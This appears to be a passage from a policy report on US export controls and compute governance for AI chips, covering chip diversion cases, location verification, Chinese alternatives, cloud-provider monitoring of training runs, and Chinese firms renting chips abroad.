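The Data Center Validated End-User programme shows how the United States can use access to chips to set rules for the rest of a site. BIS created it in autumn 2024 by extending an older programme for trusted recipients in China and India.

The data-centre company, or an exporter on its behalf, applies for advance approval. The application covers ownership, the equipment wanted, current and likely customers, physical and network security, and procedures for complying with export rules. A committee of officials from several departments reviews it, and the United States may seek assurances from the host government. In return for approval, the operator must keep records, report to BIS and admit American officials for on-site reviews.

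Most of these duties concern layers 5 and 6. To get the chips, a company in another country agrees to tell the US government who its customers are and to let American officials into a building they would otherwise have no right to enter. The host country could object to the inspections, but its data centre might then lose the approval.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have used approvals to buy chips in the same way to influence where companies built, which is a layer 1 decision. Under its "universal" version of the status, a company could have put no more than a quarter of its AI computing power outside the United States and a group of close allies, and no more than 7 per cent in any single country outside that group.

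BIS can also take an approval away. In August 2025 it gave Samsung and SK Hynix 120 days' notice that they would lose their status under the older programme for chip factories in China. The companies later obtained annual licences and the factories stayed open, but the companies now had to apply every year for permission that previously had no end date.

There seems to be no public record of a data centre gaining the newer status. The large foreign approvals that became public in 2025 came through ordinary licences and agreements between governments. In November 2025, for example, the Commerce Department authorised the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each, subject to security and reporting requirements. The programme is therefore better evidence of what the US government would like to demand than of what operators have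 accepted, though the Gulf licences suggest that buyers will accept similar terms in exchange for enough chips.

### Server makers and resellers as a weak point

A chip designer usually has no direct contract with the site where its chips end up. Huang told senators that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, which combine them with other companies' components and sell the finished machines to data centres or cloud providers. The computer maker may sell through a reseller, and an integrator may take delivery before the owner does.

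Each company in this chain deals mainly with the next buyer. Nvidia knows which server maker bought a chip, and the server maker knows who ordered the server, but neither automatically knows whether that buyer has resold it. Export law applies to every resale, but it can be enforced only if someone reports the resale or an investigator finds it. At layer 4, the supplier can therefore have legal control over a chip without knowing who has it.

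The problem is smaller for hyperscalers, which buy in bulk and install the machines in data centres they run themselves. It is larger for new cloud companies that buy through intermediaries, especially in countries where many such companies have appeared quickly. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) gives an example of an American intermediary, International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company that set up its Asia-Pacific hub in Malaysia in 2026. It and other Nvidia partners in the region will have to take account of Nvidia's new requirements.

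In Hendrix (2026), *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the committee, named smuggling, intermediaries in third countries and remote access as the ways around the controls. The first two exploit gaps at layer 4. With remote access, the chips may never leave their approved site.

### Diversion cases

The US Department of Justice announced one of the clearest cases in December 2025. A Texas businessman and his company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty that October to smuggling-related charges. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips, using paperwork that misstated the goods and their destinations. Investigators seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, and prosecutors charged two other men in connected cases. The court set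 the businessman's sentencing for February 2026.

At about $30,000 a chip, $160 million would buy roughly 5,000 GPUs, a small cluster by current standards but enough to train a capable model.

A larger case involves people inside layer 4. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Supermicro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers to China. They did not charge Supermicro itself. The prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers and that many of them went on to China. If the allegations are true, a chip supplier could not have relied on its server maker's sales records to show where the machines were.

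Megaspeed was still under investigation in December 2026. The New York Times reported in October 2025 that the company had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia products. American investigators suspect it of diverting advanced chips to China, which Megaspeed denies. Nvidia also denies wrongdoing. Huang testified that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips, that recent press reports had raised further questions, and that Nvidia was still looking into them.

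The case shows both the strength and the limits of a supplier's power. Nvidia cut off Megaspeed, a large customer, on suspicion, well before any court had ruled. But if the suspicion was right, the refusal came too late to affect the chips Megaspeed already had.

Known smuggling cases probably account for only part of the total. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The range is wide because people outside the trade can observe so little of it. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, calls the diversion indisputable but its exact volume unknown. Even the median would be a small share of Nvidia's output, so most chips seem to go where the supplier and the government expect, but it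 would be a substantial addition for China.

### What BIS can check

BIS is small relative to the number of chips it has to track. Congress gave it about $191 million for the 2025 fiscal year and about $235 million for 2026, to enforce controls on everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. Grunewald and Fist found that one export control officer covered Southeast Asia and Australia, the region at the centre of many diversion cases. In recent years the agency has carried out more than a thousand end-use checks a year across all the goods it controls.

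In an end-use check, an official visits the recipient and compares the equipment with the export records. The visit can establish that the right servers were in the building that day, but not that they stayed there. BIS also needs the host government or the company to cooperate, and a refusal may be the most useful information it gets from the check.

Suppliers also make visits. NVIDIA says it will keep checking at customers' sites that products are still where they are permitted to be. It can send more people than BIS and knows the machines better, but it also earns money from the customers it inspects. Huang conceded in the written testimony that no company can stop smuggling alone.

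### Checking a chip's location from a distance

Location verification could extend these checks to far more chips than inspectors can visit. CSET favours a system based on pings, or short messages sent over the internet. A server at a known place sends a chip a message, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. The message has to go there and back, so each millisecond of delay allows a distance of at most 100 kilometres:

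maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip delay in milliseconds

If a server in Singapore gets a reply from a chip in 5 milliseconds, the chip must be within 500 kilometres, which rules out China. If the reply takes 30 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, a range that includes southern China, but it could also be in Singapore on a slow connection. The method is therefore much better at confirming that a chip is in the right place than at proving it is in the wrong one. It also works only if the chip's signature is secure.

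A chip that is switched off does not reply to pings, so the boxed servers that Nvidia wanted to inspect at Megaspeed would not have replied. A missing reply could equally mean a fault or a delayed installation. CSET therefore treats pings as leads for inspectors to follow up in person. It finds that a ping system would be affordable, though not cheap, and would make smuggling more costly, but warns that the system's shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention.

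Some of CSET's recommendations address the weakness at layer 4. CSET says a single body, such as BIS, the chip designer or a trusted third party, should know where each chip is supposed to be, even after several resales. It also says a third party certified by BIS should run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia's arrangement does not obviously meet that standard.

Fleet Intelligence is the most widely deployed product of this kind. It uses server data and communication delays to judge whether chips are at authorised sites, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Going by Epoch AI's ownership data, these would make up only a few per cent of the world's AI computing power, even if each were several times as powerful as an H100. The new requirement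 should raise the number, though a company that intends to divert chips is the least likely to install the tool honestly.

In early December 2026, a legal requirement for security mechanisms on exported advanced chips was close but not yet in force. The Chip Security Act, first introduced in May 2025, would make the Commerce Department impose this requirement within a year of enactment. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version lets the department choose among software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. Rehman, who has no legal training, objects that a company could move equipment before audits held at predictable times. This criticism of the wording is fair, though the department could still insist on surprise visits.

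The chip industry has questioned whether tracking is practical. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review report, says that Nvidia's representatives had privately told Congressman Bill Foster, who co-sponsors the bill, that the company could meet the requirements. The account is based on Foster's recollection, and Nvidia did not comment. Still, the company's decision to make Fleet Intelligence compulsory for some customers supports his account.

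Congressional leaders agreed to put the Act and two other chip bills into the annual defence bill. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) reported in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the text came out on 8 December and that the House could vote on it as soon as that week. If the bill became law that month with the deadline unchanged, the department would have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

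### Whether Chinese chips can replace American ones

The main objection to this view is that buyers can go elsewhere if American terms become too demanding. China is working to provide an alternative, and Egan reports that it has put close to $100 billion into its chip industry through a state fund. Its chips need not be as good as Nvidia's to attract buyers. Egan notes that many countries bought Chinese telecommunications equipment despite its drawbacks because the alternatives were too expensive or too difficult to obtain. Each time the US government refuses a customer, it gives that customer a reason to consider Chinese chips.

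China is limited by how many chips it can make. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. On paper, a 910C is about four-fifths as fast as an H100, so 600,000 of them would equal a little under 500,000 H100s. The UAE's allowance alone is 500,000 Nvidia chips a year, most of them likely to be much faster than an H100.

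*China's AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025) forecasts that Huawei will produce about 5 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2025, 4 per cent in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. The forecasts date from late 2025 and are based partly on Huawei's published plans, and a breakthrough in Chinese manufacturing would change them. Other Chinese companies also make AI chips. But Huawei would have to produce several times as much computing power as forecast before it could supply many large sites abroad, and Chinese customers would probably take most of the extra chips first.

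There is little sign so far that Huawei is exporting its Ascend chips in large numbers. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project with 3,000 of them, and the government withdrew the statement within a day or so. That month BIS warned that using Ascend chips could violate American export rules because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. The United States was therefore claiming authority over a Chinese substitute as well as over its own companies' products. The claim is hard to enforce inside China, but it could deter a Malaysian or Emirati company from using Ascend chips if it still wants to buy from Nvidia.

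American chips are easier to replace for some work than for others. A government that wants to run existing models for its own ministries may need only a few thousand chips, which Huawei could supply now. A company that wants to train a leading model needs far more, along with software to make them work together. American suppliers therefore have the most leverage over the largest and most ambitious sites, and the least over modest national projects.

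Egan takes the risk of substitution seriously and argues that relying too heavily on restrictions could weaken the American position. Even close allies have called for computing that does not depend on the United States. Egan proposes keeping the largest training clusters in the United States and its closest allies, and selling less powerful systems widely, with safeguards, before China can. Beijing has denounced the chip bills in Congress as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

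Egan's strategy of selling more chips abroad makes more countries dependent on American suppliers for repairs, updates and replacements. But it also puts more chips in places where BIS has few inspectors, and a customer with a large stock of recent chips can hold out longer if the next shipment does not come.

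## The view that the cloud provider is in control

A cloud provider can close a customer's account the same day, because it runs the machines and the customer only rents them, whereas a chip supplier that refuses a customer's next order may wait months for the refusal to have much effect. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using this control to regulate AI. Compute providers, the companies that supply computing to AI developers, would act as intermediaries between developers and governments, as banks do under anti-money-laundering rules. A bank identifies its customers, keeps records, questions unusual payments and can freeze an account, so the government does not have to watch every transaction itself.

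The proposal mainly concerns layer 6, although a provider often owns the chips (layer 3) too. Few companies can rent out enough chips to train a leading model, and few customers want that many. A regulator would therefore deal with a few providers, and each provider would look closely at a few customers.

In *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service*, Heim and Egan compare a cloud provider's control with control over physical chips. An exporting country can choose where a chip goes first but has no direct control over where it goes next. A provider can refuse customers from a particular country for as long as the service runs. It could also rent a hundred chips to a university and refuse to rent it ten thousand.

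### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues give providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer. As a securer, a provider protects its customers' models. For example, it can update the machines' firmware and isolate one developer's network so that another tenant cannot copy the developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that the usual precautions would stop most opportunistic thieves but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. Brackett (2025), in *Cloudbusting*, adds that neoclouds lack a long security record, and that customers desperate for chips may overlook this.

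As a record keeper, a cloud provider stores information about who used which machines and when. If an AI system caused a financial loss, investigators could ask the provider who had rented the machines it ran on. Keeping these records requires little new work, since providers already do so for billing and fraud prevention.

A cloud provider acting as a verifier checks what its customers say. Suppose a developer tells the government that it used its rented chips to train several small models, which the law does not require it to report, instead of one large one. The provider could compare that statement with its own usage records and report a mismatch.

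As an enforcer, a provider limits or ends a customer's access. If the law required developers to notify the government before a large training run, the provider could withhold the chips until it saw proof of the notice. It could also slow a job down, pause it during an investigation or close the account. Providers suspend accounts routinely, so Heim and colleagues rated this kind of enforcement highly feasible. But they thought a provider that couldn't see the customer's code or data would be unable to block just one model on rented machines and leave the customer's other work alone.

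A provider still needs a reason in its contract or in law to cut off a customer. It can write its own terms of service, and Microsoft used its terms in 2025 to withdraw some services from an Israeli military unit. When Heim and colleagues wrote, the US government's legal authority to restrict customers was narrower than providers' technical power to do so. Rules proposed at the time would have let the government make providers restrict foreign customers with a pattern of malicious cyber activity. It had no explicit authority to make them stop a foreign customer from training a model that someone might misuse later, and the proposed rules did not cover American developers.

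Timing also limits enforcement. If the provider closes an account halfway through a training run, the run stops, at least until the customer finds other machines. Closing the account after the run ends may achieve little, because the customer may already have copied the model elsewhere.

### What a provider can learn without reading customer data

When a customer rents, say, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days, the order shows the provider the type and number of chips and how fast the network between them must be, and the bill shows the hours of use. The customer can hardly falsify this information, because the provider supplied the machines. In 2024, Heim and colleagues wrote that an order for tens of thousands of chips on a fast network was a strong hint that the customer planned a large training run.

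Power use can help distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model for users. According to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), training keeps thousands of chips at or near full power for days or months, and an interruption can cut a site's load to between 20 and 25 per cent of normal within seconds. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) explain in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* that during training the chips calculate together at high power, then exchange results at lower power, and repeat this cycle about once a second. Inference has no such regular cycle because requests arrive at random.

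Network traffic provides separate evidence. During training, the machines constantly exchange data with one another in regular patterns and send little to the internet, whereas a chatbot service receives questions and returns answers all day. The provider can measure the volume, timing and destination of this traffic without reading its contents.

Counters built into the chips record how busy the processors and memory are. In interviews with six providers between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues found that companies often already collected such data to improve their services.

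Heim and colleagues use the term "workload classification" for sorting jobs by type. A provider would first list the machines it offers that are powerful enough to train a leading model, then collect examples of known jobs on them and look for distinguishing features. It would ask each large customer to declare what it was doing, compare the declaration with the measurements, and follow up if the two disagreed or the result was unclear.

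Low numerical precision is a poor sign that a workload is inference rather than training. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers also train large models at low precision, although people sometimes assume that training needs more precise numbers. Changes in methods and hardware will alter the other patterns that distinguish training from inference too, so providers would have to keep updating their tests.

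### Counting the operations

Compute accounting estimates how much computing a customer has used. The simplest version needs only the order, the bill and an assumption about how busy the chips were:

operations = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

Nvidia rates the H100 at about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Heim and colleagues assume a utilisation of 34 per cent, meaning that the chips do about a third of the work they could do in theory. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so for this customer:

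10,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.34 × 7,776,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10^25 operations

The result is an estimate for the whole account. The customer might have trained one model or twenty, or spent half the time serving users. Dividing the total among jobs requires workload classification.

The total depends heavily on the assumed speed. In an example, Heim and colleagues say that 60,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in 90 days at the same utilisation. That implies about 630 trillion operations a second per chip, well below Nvidia's figure. Using that speed would reduce this customer's total to 1.7 × 10^25. A provider that can read the chips' counters can replace some of these assumptions with measurements.

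Executive Order 14110, signed by President Biden in 2023 but no longer in force, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A single training run using all the computing of the customer in the example would have reached about a quarter of that. The same run would be well over the threshold in the EU's AI Act, which, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations.

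The United States now has a threshold of a different kind. Its November 2026 rule on remote access, which concerns data centres serving companies from China and certain other countries, applies above 12 million aggregate TPP, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). TPP multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the length in bits of the numbers it works on:

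- one H100: 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 TPP
- 10,000 H100s: about 158 million TPP
- the threshold: 12 million ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

The customer's order is therefore about 13 times the threshold before any job has begun. A provider can check a capacity limit like this much more easily than a limit on operations, because it does not have to record hours or judge the type of work. However, a capacity limit is a cruder measure of what the customer can achieve. At 34 per cent utilisation, 760 H100s would take more than 12 years to perform 10^26 operations.

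### What researchers have tested since 2024

Heim and colleagues called workload classification "likely feasible" on limited evidence. Earlier researchers had used data from more than 3,000 jobs to tell ten kinds of AI model apart with 95 per cent accuracy. Heim and colleagues warned that those jobs were more uniform than real customers' work, and that even a 5 per cent error rate might be too high for reports to a regulator.

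Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested the idea more directly in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They ran about 1,400 jobs on nine models of Nvidia GPU and took readings every second from nine built-in counters, including power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was 98.2 per cent accurate in identifying whether a job was training. It missed about 1 per cent of training runs and wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other jobs.

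Even with those low error rates, many flags could be wrong, because most jobs in a cloud may not be training. If 50 of a provider's 1,000 large jobs were training runs, the classifier would find about 49 of them and wrongly flag 29 others, so more than a third of the flagged jobs would not be training runs. The provider could set a stricter test, which would miss more training runs, or ask flagged customers for an explanation before reporting anyone. Heim and colleagues recommended something close to the second option.

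Rahman and Tajdari also tried to disguise training. Their classifier detected at least 99.6 per cent of the disguised runs that used several GPUs, but only 43 to 87 per cent of the hardest cases, in which the evader knew how an earlier version of the classifier worked. The largest machines in the experiment had eight GPUs, so the results support the 2024 claim but do not prove it for a cluster of 10,000 GPUs.

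Other researchers have tried to identify workloads without using the chip's own counters. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200 and recorded its current 10 million times a second. From five-second recordings, they separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. This is good evidence that power use reveals the type of work, although a provider is unlikely to install such a probe on every chip.

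Kimpson and colleagues studied the power entering a whole data centre, which a far slower and cheaper meter can measure. In their simulations, a meter that took at least two readings a second detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise they tried still left at least 87 per cent of runs detectable over a full day. In small-scale tests, that disguise also required roughly two to four times as much computing to train an equally good model.

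If this method works at real sites, a regulator with a meter could check a provider's reports without trusting the provider. That would weaken the claim that only the company at layer 6 can know what the machines are doing. But it has so far worked only on simulated data, in which one job uses 90 per cent of the site's AI power. Picking out one customer's training run in a building with many tenants would be harder, and other work with a similar pattern of power use could set off a false alarm.

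### What four actors can see

The table compares what companies in four positions normally know about a customer. The first two rows are inferences from what a building's staff can see and its meters can measure, because *Governing Through the Cloud* deals mainly with companies that supply the machines.

| Actor | What it can see | Can it recognise training? | Can it count the operations? | What it can stop |
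|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation landlord | Contract, visitors, the customer's total power | Perhaps, with a suitable meter | Only a rough upper limit | One tenant's power or entry |
| Site operator | Deliveries, number of racks, heat, power for each rack | Probably, if one job dominates | A better upper limit, if it knows the chip | Power to particular racks |
| Provider renting whole machines | Customer's identity, type and number of chips, hours, power, network traffic | Usually, for large jobs | Yes, within a range | The account or network connection |
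| Provider selling a managed AI service | All of the above, the model in use, and the requests and answers passing through | Yes, because it runs the job | Yes, quite closely | One user or one model |

A landlord who knows the server model can estimate the number of chips from the electricity they use. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026) reports a peak of 8.4 kilowatts for an H100 server, which normally holds eight chips. The 10,000 chips in the example would fill 1,250 servers and draw about 10.5 megawatts, before cooling. A landlord who didn't know the model couldn't make this estimate, because fewer, newer and much faster chips could draw the same power.

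The third row covers bare metal, where the provider hands over a whole server and the customer installs all the software, including the operating system. The provider still controls the network, so it can measure the traffic and disconnect the customer. But it may not be able to trust the chip counters, because the readings pass through software the customer controls. Rahman and Tajdari's main result for cloud customers assumes the customer does not control the operating system, so it does not fully apply to bare metal.

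A cloud provider can see the most about how customers use AI when it sells them a managed service. Brackett describes Amazon's Bedrock, for example, which offers models from several developers, including Anthropic. The provider runs the model and could block a single user or withdraw a single model, though its contracts and privacy law may forbid its staff to read or keep what customers write. Heim and colleagues leave ready-made AI services out of their definition of a compute provider, so their doubts about blocking particular models do not apply here.

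Encryption limits what the provider can see of a customer's computing. Ordinary encryption protects stored files and data in transit, but a computer normally has to decrypt data to work on it. Confidential computing, which the H100 supports, also protects code and data during processing by keeping them inside a part of the chip that even the provider's administrators cannot read. The provider would still know who the customer was, how many chips it rented, for how long, and how much power and network traffic they used. It could estimate the amount of computing from this information, but it could not check which training data the customer used.

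The same technology could let a customer prove facts to the provider without revealing the underlying data. For example, the chip could sign a statement that the customer had run a certain safety test on a model, while keeping the model secret. Heim and colleagues thought this promising in 2024 but noted that nobody had fully validated it in commercial use. They also suggested that confidential computing could prevent governments from forcing providers to hand over sensitive data, which would reduce the home government's power described earlier.

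A regulator can learn and do less when customers own their machines, because the landlord has no usage records and no account to suspend. The regulator could ask the owner for readings from the chips, but *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) warns that current GPUs offer few readings an outsider can trust, and that a capable owner could modify the hardware. The paper instead proposes timing the chips' calculations and memory use, which gives statistical signs of activity but cannot identify a job with certainty.

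### Privacy and cost

Customers may object to a provider that watches them for the government. Heim and colleagues reply that the provider needs only usage data, most of which it already has, and that it could keep the data to itself unless it suspected a violation. American law seems to allow this. *Compute Monitoring*, a law journal article, argues that usage figures may get less privacy protection than encrypted content because customers have already shared them with a company. It also argues that requiring providers to disclose routine usage data is probably constitutional, but that requiring burdensome or subjective reports could raise free-speech problems.

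Foreign customers have more reason to worry. Heim and colleagues themselves point out that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts. A European developer might accept checks by its own government but not by the US government. They suggest that American providers could report on such customers to the relevant allied government, which would then share some information with the United States. That might satisfy close allies, but it would do little to reassure countries that distrust both the United States and the ally.

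Cost is a less serious problem if the rules cover only the largest customers. Heim and colleagues have in mind computing jobs that cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and a thorough background check would add little to that. But strict rules could strengthen the hyperscalers, because small providers would need the same monitoring tools as Amazon with far fewer customers to pay for them.

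### Shell companies and divided work

A provider's records are useful only if it knows who the customer is. A customer can give a false name or sign up through a shell company, and AI now makes documents easier to forge. Heim and colleagues recommend the extra checks that banks make on risky clients, such as tracing the people who ultimately own a company and commissioning intelligence reports about them. These checks are practical for a few dozen large customers, but they are not foolproof. Nvidia's unresolved questions about Megaspeed suggest that even a large customer can be hard to check.

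A developer could also split its work among several providers so that each saw only a small job. Heim and colleagues argue that a new generation of models usually needs about ten times as much computing power as the last. If the legal threshold were just above what the current generation needs, a developer would need more than ten large providers to train the next model unnoticed, and the work would be slow and awkward to coordinate.

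That argument is persuasive for the largest models but weaker for those just above the threshold. A developer that wanted only twice the permitted amount would need just three providers. The growth of neoclouds since 2024 has also given developers more providers to choose from.

Seferis and Fist conclude in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* that providers could probably detect such divided work. Heim and colleagues recommend monitoring how fast a customer uses computing power as well as the total, so that a provider would notice a very fast job even if the customer moved it elsewhere before reaching the limit. Providers would still have to share information to connect the parts of a divided job. Sharing raises problems with commercial secrecy and competition law, and it works only if each provider can recognise training.

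### Developers that are their own providers

The proposal assumes that the provider is independent of the developer, but many leading developers rent little or no computing, so they would be reporting on themselves. Google, Meta and SpaceX own the chips that their AI laboratories use. Epoch AI estimates that in December 2025 those three laboratories accounted for just over half of the computing used by the five leading developers.

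Close partners have a similar conflict of interest. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and Microsoft in OpenAI, so each gains if its customer makes rapid progress. Heim and colleagues recognise that such pairs could collude on false reports. They propose whistleblower protection, direct inspections, and licences that providers could lose for breaking the rules. These measures are sensible, but most would give government staff the work that the proposal was supposed to leave to providers. An outside power meter of the kind Kimpson and colleagues simulated would be especially useful because it does not depend on the company's records.

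Customers can also move to providers in countries with looser rules, so Heim and colleagues consider international agreement essential. One option they discuss is to sell advanced chips only to countries that join the scheme. The provider's control would then depend partly on the chip supplier's, since providers in countries outside the scheme could take on these customers only if they could get enough chips.

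### What became of the US customer-identification proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed that providers identify customers above a certain level of computing, keep records, and report those that matched the government's description of high risk. The government would review the level regularly as training methods improved. The United States came close to adopting part of this system.

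In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a broader rule. It would have required American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to run a customer identification programme, and would have let the department restrict access by certain foreign people or countries. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models. The law firm Blank Rome says the proposal drew on Executive Order 13984, on malicious cyber activity, which President Trump signed in January 2021, and Executive Order 14110, on AI, which President Biden signed in October 2023.

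Critics objected mainly to the breadth of the identity checks, which covered every foreign customer, including those renting ordinary web servers. The technology think tank ITIF supported the aim of keeping malicious foreign users off American clouds but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had already raised concerns about privacy and the competitiveness of American providers. Heim and colleagues argued for checks on customers at the frontier of AI and did not defend the broad version.

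Comments closed in April 2024. The new administration rescinded Order 14110 in January 2025, which removed the main basis for reporting large training runs. The identity checks had an earlier basis in Order 13984, so the rescission did not by itself end them, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Know-your-customer duties have since returned through export controls. For example, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires chip buyers in China to screen their customers. The November 2026 rule gives data centres in other countries a reason to find out where a customer's ultimate parent company is headquartered. Both rules are meant to keep computing from particular foreign users, and neither requires a provider to report an American developer's large training run, a requirement that Heim and colleagues had wanted to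 add to the original proposal.

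## Which layer should export rules attach to? The case of Chinese firms renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company needed an American licence to buy Nvidia's best chips, but could rent them in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan without one. US export rules covered shipments of chips (layer 3) but not rental (layer 6), in which the chips stay in place and only data crosses the border.

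The gap dates from 2009, when BIS concluded in an advisory opinion that supplying computing power over a network was not subject to the export rules. BIS reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS also did not count it as an export if a company let foreigners run a program on its American server but not download it.

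Those opinions came before it was common to rent chips for training large AI models. A factory that wants a machine tool needs the tool itself, but an AI developer needs only the results of the chips' calculations and can download a finished model from another country. Who owns the chips makes little difference to the developer while the rental contract lasts.

Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, according to *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), published by the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. At least eleven state-linked Chinese entities have also sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Chinese customers have reserved much of Southeast Asia's new capacity under contracts of five to seven years. The Wall Street Journal reported that Malaysian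 data centres from Johor to Senawang had become a key source of computing for China's leading AI companies, according to the newsletter *AI* (Parekh, 2026).

Parekh argues that the US government mostly chose this system, and Tan's account supports that. BIS could have restricted remote use by attaching conditions to chip licences, but historically it did not. It also had few licences to attach conditions to in Southeast Asia, because most buyers there did not need a licence.

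### Two rentals, layer by layer

INF Tech is a Shanghai start-up that trains AI systems for finance and science. Tan cites a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that INF Tech was using around 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. According to the Journal, the telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison bought the chips from Aivres, a Californian server maker. The order was for 32 racks of 72 chips each.

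Tencent, one of China's largest internet companies, made a much bigger deal. According to Tan, it agreed in December 2025 to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 Nvidia B200 chips, also of the Blackwell generation. The Financial Times named the provider as Datasection, a Tokyo company, and the location as Osaka.

The press reports are mostly about layers 3 and 6. The table's entries for the other layers are based on the usual business arrangements and marked as presumed.

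| Layer | INF Tech in Indonesia | Tencent in Japan | American licence needed in 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2. Land, power, construction | Local owner and utility (presumed) | Local owner and utility (presumed) | No |
| 3. Hardware | Indosat, buying from Aivres | Datasection | Not in practice |
| 4. Integration | Aivres or Indosat's contractors (presumed) | Datasection's contractors (presumed) | No |
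| 5. Operations | Indosat or its landlord (presumed) | Datasection or its landlord (presumed) | No |
| 6. Cloud | Indosat | Datasection | No |
| Customer | INF Tech | Tencent | No |

The export rules clearly covered only the shipment of the chips to Indonesia or Japan. The AI Diffusion Rule formally made chip exports anywhere in the world subject to licensing, but BIS was not enforcing it. Under the 2009 opinion, the rules did not cover renting the chips after they arrived.

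An older requirement comes closer to covering these deals. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the chips go to a third country. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that this requirement predates the Diffusion Rule and remained in force. If Tencent had bought 15,000 chips for a subsidiary in Osaka, the exporter would have needed a licence. Tencent instead rented them from a Japanese buyer, so the requirement did not apply.

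Under the guidance, the requirement covers chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies, and it is debatable who the chips in Osaka were for. A rack of 72 chips costs about $4.5 million to deploy, by Carpinelli and colleagues' figure, so 15,000 chips would cost roughly $940 million. Tencent's $1.2 billion would cover that and some of the running costs. In economic terms the cluster was close to being Tencent's, although Datasection owned it.

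Tan calls such rentals "perfectly legal", which fits BIS's published opinions. But Morrison Foerster warns that the November 2026 rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier deployments that gave Chinese companies remote access. Providers therefore cannot be certain that BIS will leave their past deals alone.

### Earlier attempts to close the gap

The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025, would have limited rental indirectly. It would have capped the chips that Indonesian companies could import, leaving fewer to rent to anyone. Japan would have had much looser limits as a close ally, so the cap alone would probably not have stopped Tencent's deal. The rule also covered the weights of certain advanced AI models. BIS formally rescinded the rule in November 2026.

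Congress has considered a more direct approach, the Remote Access Security Act, which would redefine "exports" to include remote access to computing. BIS could then require cloud providers to check that their customers were unrestricted or had a licence, and could seek civil and criminal penalties against providers in the United States or abroad that did not comply. The bill would not oblige BIS to use these powers.

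The House passed a version in 2024 as part of a package of bills on China, but it stalled in the Senate. According to Tan, the House had passed a revised version by May 2026, with support from both parties and opposition from industry groups and some foreign governments. The bill was still pending in early December, according to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

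### What the November 2026 rule requires

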